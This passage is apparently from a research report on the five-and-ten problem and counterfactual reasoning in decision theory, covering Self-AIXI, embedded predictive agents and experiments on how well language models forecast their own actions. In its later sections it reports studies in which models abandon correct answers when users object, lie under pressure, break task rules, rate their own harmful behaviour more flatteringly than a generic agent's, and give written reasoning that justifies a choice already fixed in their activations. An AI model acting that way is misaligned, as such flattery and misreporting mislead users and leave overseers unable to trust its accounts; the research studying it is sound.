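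2. The agent values this contract by its conditional expectation, so it is worth 0.002 × (10 − 2.50), or 1.5 cents. It buys the contract for 1 cent.
3. While the agent is choosing, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for half a cent.
4. The agent now uses its counterfactual expectations. If it took the $10 it would end up with $10, so the contract would pay nothing. If it took the $5 the contract would be void. So it sells.
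5. The agent has lost half a cent, whichever bill it takes.

The loss can't exceed the contract's initial value, which is the action's probability times the gap between the two expectations. Demski noticed this in his first version of the argument, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, and concluded that disagreement becomes more tenable as an action becomes less likely. In the comments, a reader raised the cosmic-ray problem and pointed out that a bet large enough to tempt the agent into the unlikely action changes the decision problem. Demski replied with bets too small to affect the choice, on which the agent loses 0.9 millionths of a unit of utility. Actions with probability zero allow no proper Dutch book, because the agent would pay nothing for the contract. The argument is therefore weakest for unlikely actions, which agents are most likely to misjudge.

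Another reader objected that whether the agent is certain to lose depends on where the action probability comes from. If an agent takes the other bill only in forced trials, it sells the contract back when it makes its intended choice, where the contract is worthless anyway. It keeps the contract in the trials, where the contract pays, so it doesn't lose for certain. Demski accepted this, but answered that a theory of rational choice should give good advice to such an agent too, and that the advice here would be to accept a sure loss.

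Even where the argument works, it doesn't require the agent to take the $10. An agent that trusts its counterfactual expectation of $10 takes the $10. Then c rises to 0.9985, its conditional expectation rises to $9.985, and the two estimates nearly agree. But an agent that lowers its counterfactual expectation to $2.50 is also safe from the bookmaker, and it takes the $5. Demski's constraint excludes only agents whose two estimates differ, so it allows this agent, whose estimates are both bad.

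He suggests that the right estimate might win out if an agent cares enough about future rounds and knows that the world has no traps. A large disagreement about an action is then a reason to try it, since the result would be valuable information. He conjectures that the two expectations converge in such environments. This exploration would be more purposeful than a coin toss, but it needs the assumption that there are no traps.

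### Equal to the conditional, but not computed from it

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski wants counterfactual expectations to match conditional ones in real situations without being computed from them. If the two must agree, it seems simplest to use EDT and drop counterfactuals, but he resists this because an EDT agent never crosses the bridge in the Troll Bridge problem.

Consider an agent whose conditional and counterfactual expectations are both 10 for crossing and 0 for staying. The argument from Löb's theorem begins by supposing that the agent has proved that crossing brings −10. Its conditional expectation for crossing would then fall to −10, but its counterfactual expectation need not change, so it would still cross, for a good reason, and the troll would leave it alone. The existence of the proof therefore doesn't imply that crossing brings −10, and the argument fails.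 Since the agent finds no such proof, its conditional expectation also stays at 10, and the two expectations never actually differ.

It is hard to get them to match without forcing them to. Demski's example is a repeated Newcomb's problem. The small box holds $1, and the big box holds $10 if a perfect predictor expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the agent is equally likely to take one box or two. A trader who thinks the contents are independent of the choice values taking one box at $5 and taking two at $6. A trader who thinks the prediction tracks the choice correctly values them at $10 and $1.

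The agent takes one box and gets $10. If the market trades in counterfactual claims that stay open forever, the first trader concludes that the big box was full and that two boxes would have paid $11. Nothing ever refutes this, and the second trader has probably lost the money staked on two boxes paying $1. If the market trades in conditional bets, it refunds all bets on two boxes, and the second trader profits from the bet on one box. Demski therefore prefers conditional bets.

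But refunds also let Garrabrant's wealthy trader misprice the $10 forever at no cost, so Demski expects to need the chicken rule as well. He also wants the refundable bet to be a basic contract, not one that traders assemble from ordinary shares, because the price of an assembled contract has to fall as soon as someone proves that crossing leads to disaster. A basic contract could keep its price as long as real crossings went well. He calls this "a radical rejection of the ratio formula". Unlike most philosophers who treat conditional probability as basic, he would give up the formula even when the condition has positive probability.

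He hasn't constructed such a market. Benson-Tilsen, in *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, describes a simpler scheme that can be written as an algorithm. (A Garrabrant inductor is another name for a logical inductor.) Each trader takes a candidate action as input and makes separate predictions for it, so the agent gets one forecast per action without dividing by anything. But the scheme scores traders only on their predictions for the action the agent took, so as long as the agent takes the $5, a trader can predict anything about the $10 without affecting its score. Benson-Tilsen writes that the scheme "probably suffers from spurious counterfactuals".

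None of these designs include human feedback, which Demski mentions as a source of evidence about untaken actions. An agent working alone never sees what the other action would have led to, but a human supervisor could comment on it. People couldn't grade every untaken action, so he suggests they focus on the agent's expectations that look badly wrong.

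## What happens when an agent is built on a model of its own behaviour?

Demski's unbuilt market would have to price an action the agent never takes while learning to predict which action it does take. Two existing designs start from self-prediction, so they are a good test of whether self-prediction does harm. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that learns which policy it is following. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes one that predicts its actions and observations with a single model. Both designs descend from AIXI, which plans its whole future against a weighted mixture of every computable environment. Neither paper discusses the five-and-ten problem, so the examples with bills below are this report's own illustrations of the papers' formulas.

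### Self-AIXI

Catt and colleagues wanted an agent that would end up performing as well as AIXI while doing far less planning. Their agent, Self-AIXI, has two separate sets of beliefs. One is a distribution over environments, which it updates on what it observes. The other is a distribution over policies, meaning rules that turn a history into an action, which it updates on what it does. It scores each action a by

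Q(a) = Σ ω(π) · w(ν) · Q(a; π, ν), summing over policies π and environments ν,

where ω and w are the current weights, and Q(a; π, ν) is the discounted reward the agent would collect in environment ν by taking a now and following π afterwards. It takes the action with the highest score. So it optimises only the present step and uses the forecast of its own behaviour for everything later. As it watches itself choose, the forecast comes to include these improvements, and the next step improves on a better forecast.

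Suppose the agent faces the two bills once, knows what each pays, and gives probability 0.99 to taking the $5. Nothing happens after the choice, so the policies don't affect Q. Q is 5 for the $5 and 10 for the $10, so the agent takes the $10. If it later becomes certain that it always takes the $10, Q for the $5 is still 5. The formula never divides by an action probability, so 0/0 never arises.

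The agent can evaluate an action it doesn't take because each environment in the mixture is a function that takes the action as an input. A chess program has this same division between player and game, which Emmy lacks. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) remarks that one way of defining Q makes Self-AIXI a kind of one-step causal, rather than evidential, decision theorist.

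The quality of that answer depends entirely on w. If the agent put 60% of its weight on environments where the $10 bill is a worthless fake, it would value the bill at $4 and take the $5, whatever it believed about its own habits.

### Two doors

A bad self-forecast can still hurt Self-AIXI when the choice between the bills is one step away. Suppose that every round it picks a door. Behind the left door is $7. Behind the right door are the $5 and the $10, and it may take one. The agent knows all this. It has two hypotheses about its own policy:

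- with weight 0.99, it goes left, and would take the $5 if it ever went right;
- with weight 0.01, it goes left, and would take the $10 if it ever went right.

The agent then values the right door at 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 10 = $5.05, so it goes left. The second hypothesis is true, because if the agent did go right, it would compare the two bills directly and take the $10. But the hypotheses differ only about what happens behind the right door, so going left gives the agent no evidence about which is true, and the weights stay at 0.99 and 0.01 forever. The agent loses $3 a round because it underestimates how well it would choose.

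This is a spurious counterfactual about the agent itself. Taylor's sequential example also had an earlier choice and a later one that failed to coordinate, but there the error came from correlated mistakes.

### What the convergence theorem assumes

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected future reward, calculated with its own mixture of environments, approaches that of an optimal planner with the same mixture. The theorem assumes that the true environment and Self-AIXI's own policy both have positive prior weight. The agent with the two doors satisfies both assumptions but never recovers.

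A third assumption, that the policy is sensible off-policy, rules it out. This means, roughly, that when the agent takes an action it wouldn't normally take, its shortfall from optimal play grows by a factor of less than 1/γ, where γ is the discount per step. If the agent chooses a door one day and receives the payoff the next, with γ = 0.9, the self-forecast's shortfall from the best policy is about 1.39 times as large behind the right door as behind the left, which exceeds the limit of 1.11.

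Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except in some exotic cases, but Meulemans and colleagues show that it fails for simplicity-weighted mixtures like AIXI's. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) also calls the assumptions behind the original proof unjustified, and proposes adding epsilon exploration to Self-AIXI. The paper states that this version becomes nearly optimal in the long run without the disputed assumptions.

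Random exploration solves the problem for the agent with the two doors. Suppose it picks a door at random on 2% of rounds, which takes it through the right one on 1% of rounds, and that both hypotheses about its policy allow for these random choices. The first time it goes through the right door, it will almost certainly take the $10. The second hypothesis made that 99 times as likely as the first did, so the odds, which were 99 to 1 in favour of the first, become even. The agent now values the right door at $7.50 and starts choosing it.

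The experiments in Catt and colleagues' paper test self-prediction only in combination with random exploration. They compared simplified versions of Self-AIXI and AIXI on five small games, for 10,000 steps each. The agents differed only in how they simulated possible futures, where Self-AIXI used its self-forecast to guess its later moves and AIXI guessed at random. Self-AIXI did better in three games (in a maze it averaged a reward of 1.08 per step against −1.0) and about equally well in the other two. Both agents also acted at random with a probability that started at 20% and shrank by a thousandth of its value each step, so each took about 200 random actions. The results are evidence that self-forecasts help a planner with little compute, but the random actions gave these agents some chance to discover actions they underrated.

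### One model for actions and observations

Self-AIXI keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Meulemans and colleagues think this is a mistake when the world contains similar agents. Their agent has one distribution, ρ, over whole universes, each of which generates both the agent's actions and its observations. The agent updates on both. If it finds itself cooperating, this can be evidence that a copy of it is also cooperating.

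In one example, two identical agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and each cares only about the current round. Each initially gives probability α to the other being a copy, and otherwise treats the other as an independent draw from a pool of policies. Both begin by defecting. Each round of matching moves is evidence that the other is a copy, and if α is large enough, both eventually switch to cooperating and never stop. With α at 10%, they switch once an independent policy would have had less than a 1 in 9 chance of defecting in every round so far.

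For this agent, the prediction of an observation e after history h and action a is a ratio:

ρ(e | h, a) = ρ(h, a, e) / ρ(h, a).

This is EDT, as Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge. It brings back the division by zero, which they prevent by requiring a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that ρ must give positive probability to every possible history and action. Including one universe in which everything happens at random is enough. The requirement turns premise 2 of the bounded-reasoner reply into a definition, but here the doubt comes from the choice of prior, not from limited compute.

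They give two main ways to choose an action. The embedded best response uses these conditional predictions to plan indefinitely far ahead and ignores the forecast of its own actions. The one-step planner optimises its current action and assumes it will then act as forecast, as Self-AIXI does.

### The two bills under a joint model

Suppose ρ gives weight 0.99 to a universe where the agent takes the $5 and gets $5, and 0.01 to one where it takes the $10 and gets $10. Conditioning on taking the $10 removes the first universe, so E[U | 10] = 10. The agent takes the $10 straight away, as the bounded-reasoner reply predicts.

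Now divide the remaining weight differently, still with probability 0.99 on taking the $5:

| Weight | How the agent chooses | The $10 bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.98 | always takes the $5 | real |
| 0.005 | tosses a coin every day | real |
| 0.015 | tosses a coin every day | fake, pays nothing |

Taking the $10 has probability zero in the first universe, so that universe drops out when the agent conditions on taking it. The other two keep their relative weights of 1 to 3, so E[U | 10] is $2.50. Self-AIXI, with the same weights split into beliefs about itself and about the bill, would assign only a 1.5% probability to the bill being fake. It would value the $10 at $9.85 and take it.

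The joint agent goes wrong because its beliefs about its own actions are coupled to its beliefs about its environment, so it treats having taken the $10 as evidence that the bill is fake. Meulemans and colleagues prove that without this coupling, the agent behaves like one that models its actions and its environment separately. But coupling also lets the agent cooperate with its copy, and they show that a prior weighted by simplicity always includes some coupling.

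If the agent takes the $5 every day, both coin-tossing universes lose half their weight relative to the first each time. After ten days the agent gives the $10 a probability of about 1 in 100,000. The ratio between the two doesn't change, so the estimate stays at $2.50. (A strict grain of uncertainty also needs a universe with random payoffs, whose weight can be too small to matter.)

Whether the agent recovers depends on how it plans. Trying the $10 once costs $2.50 on average, but there is a 25% chance of learning that it can earn $5 more every day afterwards. An agent using the embedded best response tries it if its daily discount factor γ is above 2/3. The one-step planner never does, however patient it is. Conditional on taking the $10, it believes it is in a coin-tossing universe, so it forecasts that it will go on tossing coins instead of using what it learns, and average $3.75 a day,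 which is less than the $5 it gets now. With γ at 0.9, it would have to optimise its next ten choices, instead of one, before the experiment looked worthwhile.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that planners need the sensible off-policy condition to approach an optimal response to their own beliefs if they look a fixed number of steps ahead, but not if their horizon keeps growing.

Patience doesn't help if the agent suspects that, instead of the bill being fake, anyone who touches the $10 gets nothing ever again, a hypothesis like the hell in Leike and Hutter's example. Trying the $10 then has an expected value of $2.50 a day forever, against a certain $5 a day, so the agent won't try it at any discount rate. Meulemans and colleagues call such beliefs dogmatic. They prove that for any environment and any deterministic policy, there are beliefs that make the policy a best response and that experience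 never contradicts. "Always take the $5" is one such policy. They conclude that Bayesian learning isn't enough and that agents need robust exploration, which they leave to future work.

These cases all require the agent to be uncertain about what the bills pay. In the simpler games that Meulemans and colleagues study first, each agent knows its own payoffs exactly and is uncertain only about what the other players will do, so the $10 is worth $10 by stipulation.

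### Positive weight on the truth

Both papers assume that the agent's prior gives some weight to the truth, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. For the joint agent, the truth is the actual universe with the agent in it. If that universe has positive weight, the agent's predictions, including those about its own actions, converge to the correct ones with probability 1.

The theorem covers only histories that actually occur. In the last example, the agent always takes the $5 and the universe in which it does so has weight 0.98, so the assumption holds and the self-forecast becomes nearly perfect. But the estimate for the $10 stays wrong. A grain of truth makes the estimate accurate for the action the agent takes. Adding a grain of uncertainty means the estimate for the other action is defined, but Premise 4 requires that estimate to be accurate too, which neither assumption guarantees.

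Even a grain of truth, meaning a prior that gives the true universe some weight, is hard to get. The agent's behaviour depends on its prior, so changing the prior to include the true universe can change which universe is true. AIXI's usual class of environments doesn't contain AIXI, because AIXI is harder to compute than anything in the class. Catt and colleagues left open which classes of policies contain Self-AIXI. Meulemans and colleagues solve the problem for their agent by giving programs access to an oracle that answers questions about predictions made with that same oracle, and they say the same methods work for Self-AIXI. No ordinary program can compute the oracle's answers exactly. So these agents have far more computing power than any machine, yet they begin unsure of their own actions and become sure by watching themselves act.

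### Counterfactuals supplied from outside

If the agent settles on one action, its remaining uncertainty about what it will do disappears in the limit. Meulemans and colleagues handle this as Taylor did, with a limit of nearby distributions. Taylor's distributions all agreed on what taking the $10 would yield, but Meulemans and colleagues allow any sequence that has a limit. An agent that always takes the $5 can therefore have a limiting estimate of either $10 or nothing for taking the $10.

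To judge whether behaviour is optimal by a common standard, they add a distribution q, which comes from outside the agent and describes how the actions of different agents depend on one another. They mix the true universe with a little of q:

(1 − ε) · truth + ε · q, with ε going to 0.

The limit uses the true consequences of an action wherever the true universe gives that action positive probability, and q alone everywhere else. Always taking the $5 is therefore optimal if the $10 pays nothing under q, but not if it pays $10.

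So q serves as a theory of logical counterfactuals, and someone has to supply it. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge this explicitly. They prefer the term "common knowledge" for solution concepts that other authors call "objective", because evaluating an action that nobody takes still requires an assumption about its consequences.

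## How well do language models predict their own actions?

For the agents in the last section, the accuracy of a self-forecast is settled by proof, but for language models it can be measured. A language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When someone uses one as an agent, it acts by writing commands that a computer carries out.

Suppose a language model has to write either "5" or "10" to say which bill it takes. Three different numbers could pass for its probability of taking the $10:

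- The literal probability is the one that the model's sampler gives to the token "10" at the moment of choice.
- The stated forecast is what the model writes when somebody asks beforehand how likely it is to take the $10.
- An outside forecast is somebody else's estimate, based on how the model has behaved or on its activations, the numbers that the network computes internally as it processes a text.

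A model's stated prediction of its action, the probability its sampler gives that action, and an observer's estimate can all differ. For example, a model might write that it will certainly take the $10 while its sampler gives "10" a probability of 0.9, and an observer with a log of its past choices might estimate 0.7.

### What the sampler guarantees

At each step the network computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The usual sampler turns the scores into probabilities with the formula

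P(token i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T), summing over all tokens j,

where T, the temperature, is a positive number that the user can set. The exponential function is never zero, so every token gets a positive probability. Suppose "10" scores 12, "5" scores 4 and everything else scores far less. At a temperature of 1, the odds are e⁸ to 1 and the model writes "5" about once in 3,000 choices. At a temperature of 0.5, it does so about once in 9 million.

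Premises 2 and 3 of the bounded-reasoner reply therefore hold automatically for literal probabilities. Limited compute has nothing to do with it, since a far larger network with the same sampler would also give every token a positive probability. The sampler really does pick the unlikely token now and then, so this is more like exploration than like an unfinished calculation. (There are exceptions. At a temperature of zero the sampler just takes the token with the highest score, and many systems discard unlikely tokens before sampling, which makes their probability exactly zero.)

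A model's stated forecasts come with no such guarantee, because the model can write "0%". *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) asked language models how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer when a user objects. With one wording of the question, 72% of the individual answers from six models were exactly 0. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B forecast 0% for every academic subject in the test, but it did abandon correct answers, more often in some subjects than in others. An agent that took this forecast literally would again be dividing by zero. So premise 2 can hold for a model's sampler even when it fails for the model's stated forecasts.

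A literal probability also covers only one token. Calculating the probability that a coding agent will delete a test file would require adding up the probabilities of every text in which it deletes the file, and there are far too many. Experimenters instead run the agent repeatedly and count how often it does so. For anything longer than a word or two, they therefore test a forecast by comparing it with the observed frequency.

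### Predicting a single answer

Most of this research builds on a 2024 experiment by Felix Binder and colleagues. They fine-tuned a model, meaning they trained it further on specialised examples, to answer questions about its own responses, such as whether it would have chosen the more wealth-seeking option. They also fine-tuned a different model, the outsider, on the same facts about the first model. Because fine-tuning had slightly changed the first model's behaviour, they trained the outsider on the changed behaviour. On new kinds of question, the first model generally predicted itself better than the outsider did. Llama-3-70B beat GPT-4o by 17 percentage points at predicting Llama-3-70B, although GPT-4o was more capable.

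They took the result as evidence of privileged access, a way of learning about yourself that other people don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates the idea with hunger. You can tell you are hungry without observing yourself, but other people must infer it from your expression, words or physiological measurements.

The outside model might also have predicted worse because it was a different kind of model. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song et al., 2025) tested this in 21 open models by comparing the probability each model gives a sentence with its answer when asked whether the sentence is grammatical. Similar models predict each other well, and every model is most similar to itself. After allowing for this, Song and colleagues found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

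In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models wrote a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game) and then judged their own sampling temperature. According to the summary in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, a different model that saw the same prompt and sentence judged the temperature just as well.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) repeats Binder's comparison with the harder question of whether a change to the prompt would change the answer. Experimenters can check this counterfactual by running the model on the changed prompt. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, were each trained on claims about themselves and on claims about the other. Training helped a great deal, even on a source of prompts that the training data didn't include, but in both cases the other model did as well as the model itself.

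Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Me, Myself, and π*, and their comparison used no fine-tuning. They asked models to predict the k-th word of their own reply to a prompt, for k from 1 to 10, without reasoning first. The best model was right 60% of the time and the worst 38%. Across this and three other tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.02). But this is a small preprint with some inconsistent details, and Song's point about resemblance applies to it too.

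*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, accepts that models are better at modelling themselves than at modelling others and attributes this to a model's access to the abstractions it has learned. Lindsey doesn't think the results show that models are explicitly aware of their own processing. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

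An agent that needs an accurate forecast of its own action can use one whether the accuracy comes from privileged access or from familiarity with similar models. The dispute over privileged access matters more for predictors like the one in Newcomb's problem, because if models lack it, an outsider with the same evidence could forecast a model's choice as well as the model can.

### What models report about their habits

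An agent may also need to forecast how it tends to act across many situations. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, such as writing insecure code, and the models could then describe the habit. One wrote, "The code I write is insecure." On a smaller scale, Naphade and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies to 500 questions with randomly assigned words. It could then answer "What will my first word likely be?", although it had never trained on that question. Training a model to do something can apparently also teach it facts about itself.

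One concentrated round of training produced these habits. Blandfort and Pawar tested habits that models have without such training, using nine evaluations of behaviours such as discrimination, lying under pressure and breaking the rules of a task. They tested six small and mid-sized models, plus Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the last three both with and without reasoning, for twelve entries in total. Within each evaluation, they measured how often a model showed the behaviour under each of many conditions and correlated these rates with forecasts of them. A correlation of 1 means that the forecasts rise and fall exactly in line with the rates, and 0 means no relation.

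| Where the forecast came from | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| The model, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, given its own record under other conditions | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, given the exact questions but asked about AI agents in general | 0.28 |
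| Other models, given the exact questions and asked about themselves | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models mostly predicted how AI assistants in general would behave. When a model could see the exact questions, its predictions correlated 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with the behaviour of other models. Similar behaviour across models doesn't explain how close these figures are. On one evaluation of agents following a policy, about 97% of the reliable variation was specific to one model, though the share was only about 4% on the evaluation of academic ability, where models agree about which subjects are hard.

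Models may still have some self-knowledge, since self-forecasts made with the exact questions correlated 0.12 with behaviour even after Blandfort and Pawar accounted for how other models behave. They warn that this could reflect a better reading of the questions rather than self-knowledge. Asking about "you" also made the answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate about 15 points below the rate they gave for a generic agent.

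### Training a model to forecast itself

Blandfort and Pawar then trained four models as Binder had, with 30,000 examples. Each example showed a prompt and asked for a property of the model's next reply, such as its second word. They tested the models on new prompts and on the original questions about habits.

| Model | Correct about single replies, before and after training | Always guessing the commonest answer | Correlation for habits, before and after |
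| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 43.2% | 0.18 → 0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 42.6% | 0.13 → 0.20 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 38.7% | 0.03 → −0.03 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 38.4% | 0.02 → 0.04 |

Before training, Llama did barely better than always guessing the most common answer, and Qwen did worse. Training made all four models fairly good at predicting a single reply but hardly changed their ability to describe their habits.

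To explain this, Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that the network computes its reply to a prompt while processing that prompt, so training only has to connect the forecast to a reply the network has already computed. A rate across thousands of prompts depends on the whole network, and no single pass through it computes that rate.

They also trained the same kinds of model on a habit directly, by showing them their own measured rates. The habit was how much more often a model endorses a behaviour when that means answering "yes" than when it means answering "no". This worked, and the correlation between Llama's forecasts and its own behaviour rose from 0.46 to 0.93. But the training also changed the habit, by 0.27 in Llama and 0.05 in Gemma, so even a model that had learned its measured rates perfectly would partly be describing its behaviour before training. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues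 have a similar problem with their priors.

### Choices that form before the written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. If they chose only at the end of that reasoning, nobody could read the choice from their activations at the start.

People can sometimes predict a language model's action from its activations before the model has reasoned about it in writing. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on a model's activations, to predict whether a reasoning model would call a tool, such as a search engine. It succeeded with very high confidence, in some cases before the model had written one token of reasoning. Shifting the activations toward the opposite decision flipped between 7% and 79% of choices, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the written reasoning often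 then justified the new choice. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also finds that linear probes can predict tool calls, with a correlation of at least 0.4 across many layers and token positions in nearly every model.

Another way to test whether a model chooses its answer early is to make it answer without reasoning. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) does this with EF-32B, a model that forecasts real-world events. The forced answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two sets from late 2025 and early 2026. So for a third or more of the questions, the immediate answer would have wrongly predicted the final one.

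*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a model that seems to decide during its reasoning whether to intervene or abstain. Before the reasoning started, a probe ranked a random case of one choice above a random case of the other 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 63% for a classifier given only the text. The choice became easy to read only near the end of the reasoning. When the model had to answer without reasoning, the probe scored 99.7% at the same point in the prompt.

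When an observer with a probe can predict a model's choice early, premise 1 still holds if the model has already chosen by then. But in that case, the length of the model's written deliberation is a poor guide to how long it stays undecided, because the observer might be nearly certain of the action while the model is still writing out arguments for both sides.

All these forecasts come from outside the model. Naphade and colleagues tested whether a model can predict where its own reasoning will lead. They ran models with reasoning ten times on each of 196 two-option ethical dilemmas to find how often the models chose each option. They compared these choices with the model's prediction of them, made without reasoning, and with its immediate answer to the dilemma. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. A logical inductor would do this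 too, since it learns to predict its later beliefs.

But asking for a prediction may only have made the model consider the dilemma more carefully. In Qwen3-32B, the request spread attention more evenly over the text at a late layer, and Naphade and colleagues conjecture that this produces a broader analysis of the dilemma, as written reasoning would. If so, the model was partly working out the answer, which is different from consulting a representation of itself.

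### Longer tasks and newer models

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) measured self-prediction over long coding tasks by having eight models forecast how many tokens they would use on each of 500 software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench. Before answering, the models could inspect the code and run commands but couldn't attempt a fix. The highest correlation between forecast and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so those forecasts accounted for about 15% of the variation in actual use. Every model tended to underestimate its use, especially of input tokens, which can run into the millions because the agent rereads its growing record at every step.

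Some of the error is unavoidable, since the same agent can use very different numbers of tokens on two runs of the same problem. But the models also had tendencies they could have known about. Some used far more tokens than others on the same problems, and their ranking by token use was about the same on problems that all of them solved and problems that none did.

Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 spent more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the task. This resembles the argument that an agent can't find out what it will do by running itself first. But GPT-5.2 made forecasts about as good as most of the others for less than 6% of the cost of the task, so a rough forecast can take far less than a full run.

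Forecasts made from outside the model also get less accurate further ahead. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained probes to predict the upcoming moves of GPT-OSS-20B, which had four possible actions at each step. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time from activations after the reasoning, compared with 42% from activations before it. For sequences of five or more moves, activations from before the reasoning gave the better forecast. Reasoning may focus the network on its next move at the expense of its longer plan.

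Blandfort and Pawar's results are also consistent with self-prediction getting worse as interactions get longer. When the model saw the exact questions, its self-forecasts had correlations of 0.26 to 0.43 with its behaviour on four single-turn evaluations, but only 0.11 and 0.22 on two evaluations where an agent uses tools over a long conversation. In the long conversations, however, the model saw only the opening, so it had to predict further ahead with less information.

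Whether newer models predict themselves better depends on the test. Token forecasts improved with each generation of Claude Sonnet. But Gemini 3 Flash Preview predicted its own k-th word correctly 43% of the time, compared with 56% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 48% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Blandfort and Pawar found no significant difference between frontier and smaller models on descriptions of their own habits, but couldn't rule out a small improvement. With the exact questions, frontier models scored 0.36 and smaller models 0.32, and frontier models predicted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own.

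None of these experiments compares the same kind of forecast across tasks that take a minute, an hour and a day, so they don't show how fast accuracy falls as tasks get longer. They also provide little evidence about rare actions, for which conditional expectations are least reliable. Ten runs on each dilemma can't distinguish a probability of 0.002 from zero, and a correlation across conditions can be high even if the forecasts for the rarest actions are wrong by a factor of ten.

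## Do language-model agents that predict themselves fall into five-and-ten errors?

A language model that forecasts its own actions badly can still take the $10, provided that the forecast plays no part in its choice. For self-prediction to make an agent take the $5 and go on taking it, four conditions have to hold together:

1. The agent chooses by comparing its own estimates of what each option would bring.
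2. Its forecast of its own choice enters those estimates.
3. It has little evidence about the option that it expects to reject.
4. Nothing makes it try that option.

The logical-inductor agent that Garrabrant's wealthy trader steers towards the $5 meets all four. Taylor's agent avoids the error because it already knows what would happen if it took each bill, and epsilon exploration works by making the agent try both bills.

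The second condition separates a five-and-ten error from a more ordinary mistake. Suppose someone eats one bad meal at a good restaurant and never goes back. Their low opinion is wrong and nothing will correct it, but it is based on the meal. They would be making a five-and-ten error if they had instead inferred that the food was bad from knowing that they wouldn't eat there. They stay away in both cases, so an experiment that records only choices can't tell the two mistakes apart.

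### One step of a tool-using agent

A coding agent might have to find out why a web page loads slowly. It can search the code for suspicious words or run a profiler, which measures how long each part of the code takes to run. It has used the search tool all session. Before acting, it writes down what each option would probably turn up, then picks one.

This agent seems to compare its own estimates, but the written comparison may not decide its action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b move through a small grid with a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move. The average probability it gave to the move it eventually made was 0.35 over the first tenth of the reasoning and 0.92 over the last quarter. In the median decision, its preferred move stopped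 changing about halfway through the reasoning. When the text announced a decision, the announcement typically came about 500 tokens after that point.

So about half of the written reasoning came too late to change the choice. The first half could still contain a real comparison, since the preferred move changed six times on average before it settled. The text also partly controls the action. When Okcu and colleagues transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the model's move followed the transplanted text. Adding one sentence that endorsed the current choice made that choice more likely. A sentence like "I usually search first" might do the same, which would let the model's prediction of its own action influence its decision.

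Ordinary training does little to teach a model to predict its own actions. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) points out that pretraining rewards knowledge of the outside world, and that common post-training methods never reward a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation. But an agent can also get a forecast from outside, for example from a memory file where it recorded its earlier choices.

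The coding agent also has little evidence about the profiler. *RATED* (2026), a paper on choosing tools for agents, notes that only the tool the agent runs produces feedback. A session full of searches therefore contains no result from the profiler. The model's training data presumably covers profilers, but the model would know much less about a tool that its company wrote last week. Once its reasoning has settled on searching, the sampler will almost never pick the profiler by chance, so the agent won't try it unless a user or a program tells it to.

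Training could also fix the action directly, so that the agent calls the search tool without weighing any options. *AutoTool* (2025) recorded 6,014 tool calls by an agent in ScienceWorld, a simulated world for science tasks. In 88.7% of cases, the agent followed a command to go somewhere with a command to look around. This is sensible, and the regular pattern doesn't prove that the agent compared nothing. An agent acting purely from such a habit has no estimate for the profiler that a self-forecast could distort. The habit may be bad, and the agent may never try the alternative, but the error would lie in the training.

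### Settling too early on one helper

Missing evidence and missing trials cause trouble for language models even without self-prediction. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model pass arithmetic questions to one of two helpers for 50 rounds. Helper A was right 60% of the time and helper B 50%. The model wasn't given these rates, but before each round it received a record of how often it had used each helper and how well each had done.

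Over 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to settle on one helper, often the worse one, within the first few rounds and stay with it. A standard bandit algorithm that gives extra credit to less-tested options mostly chose helper A.

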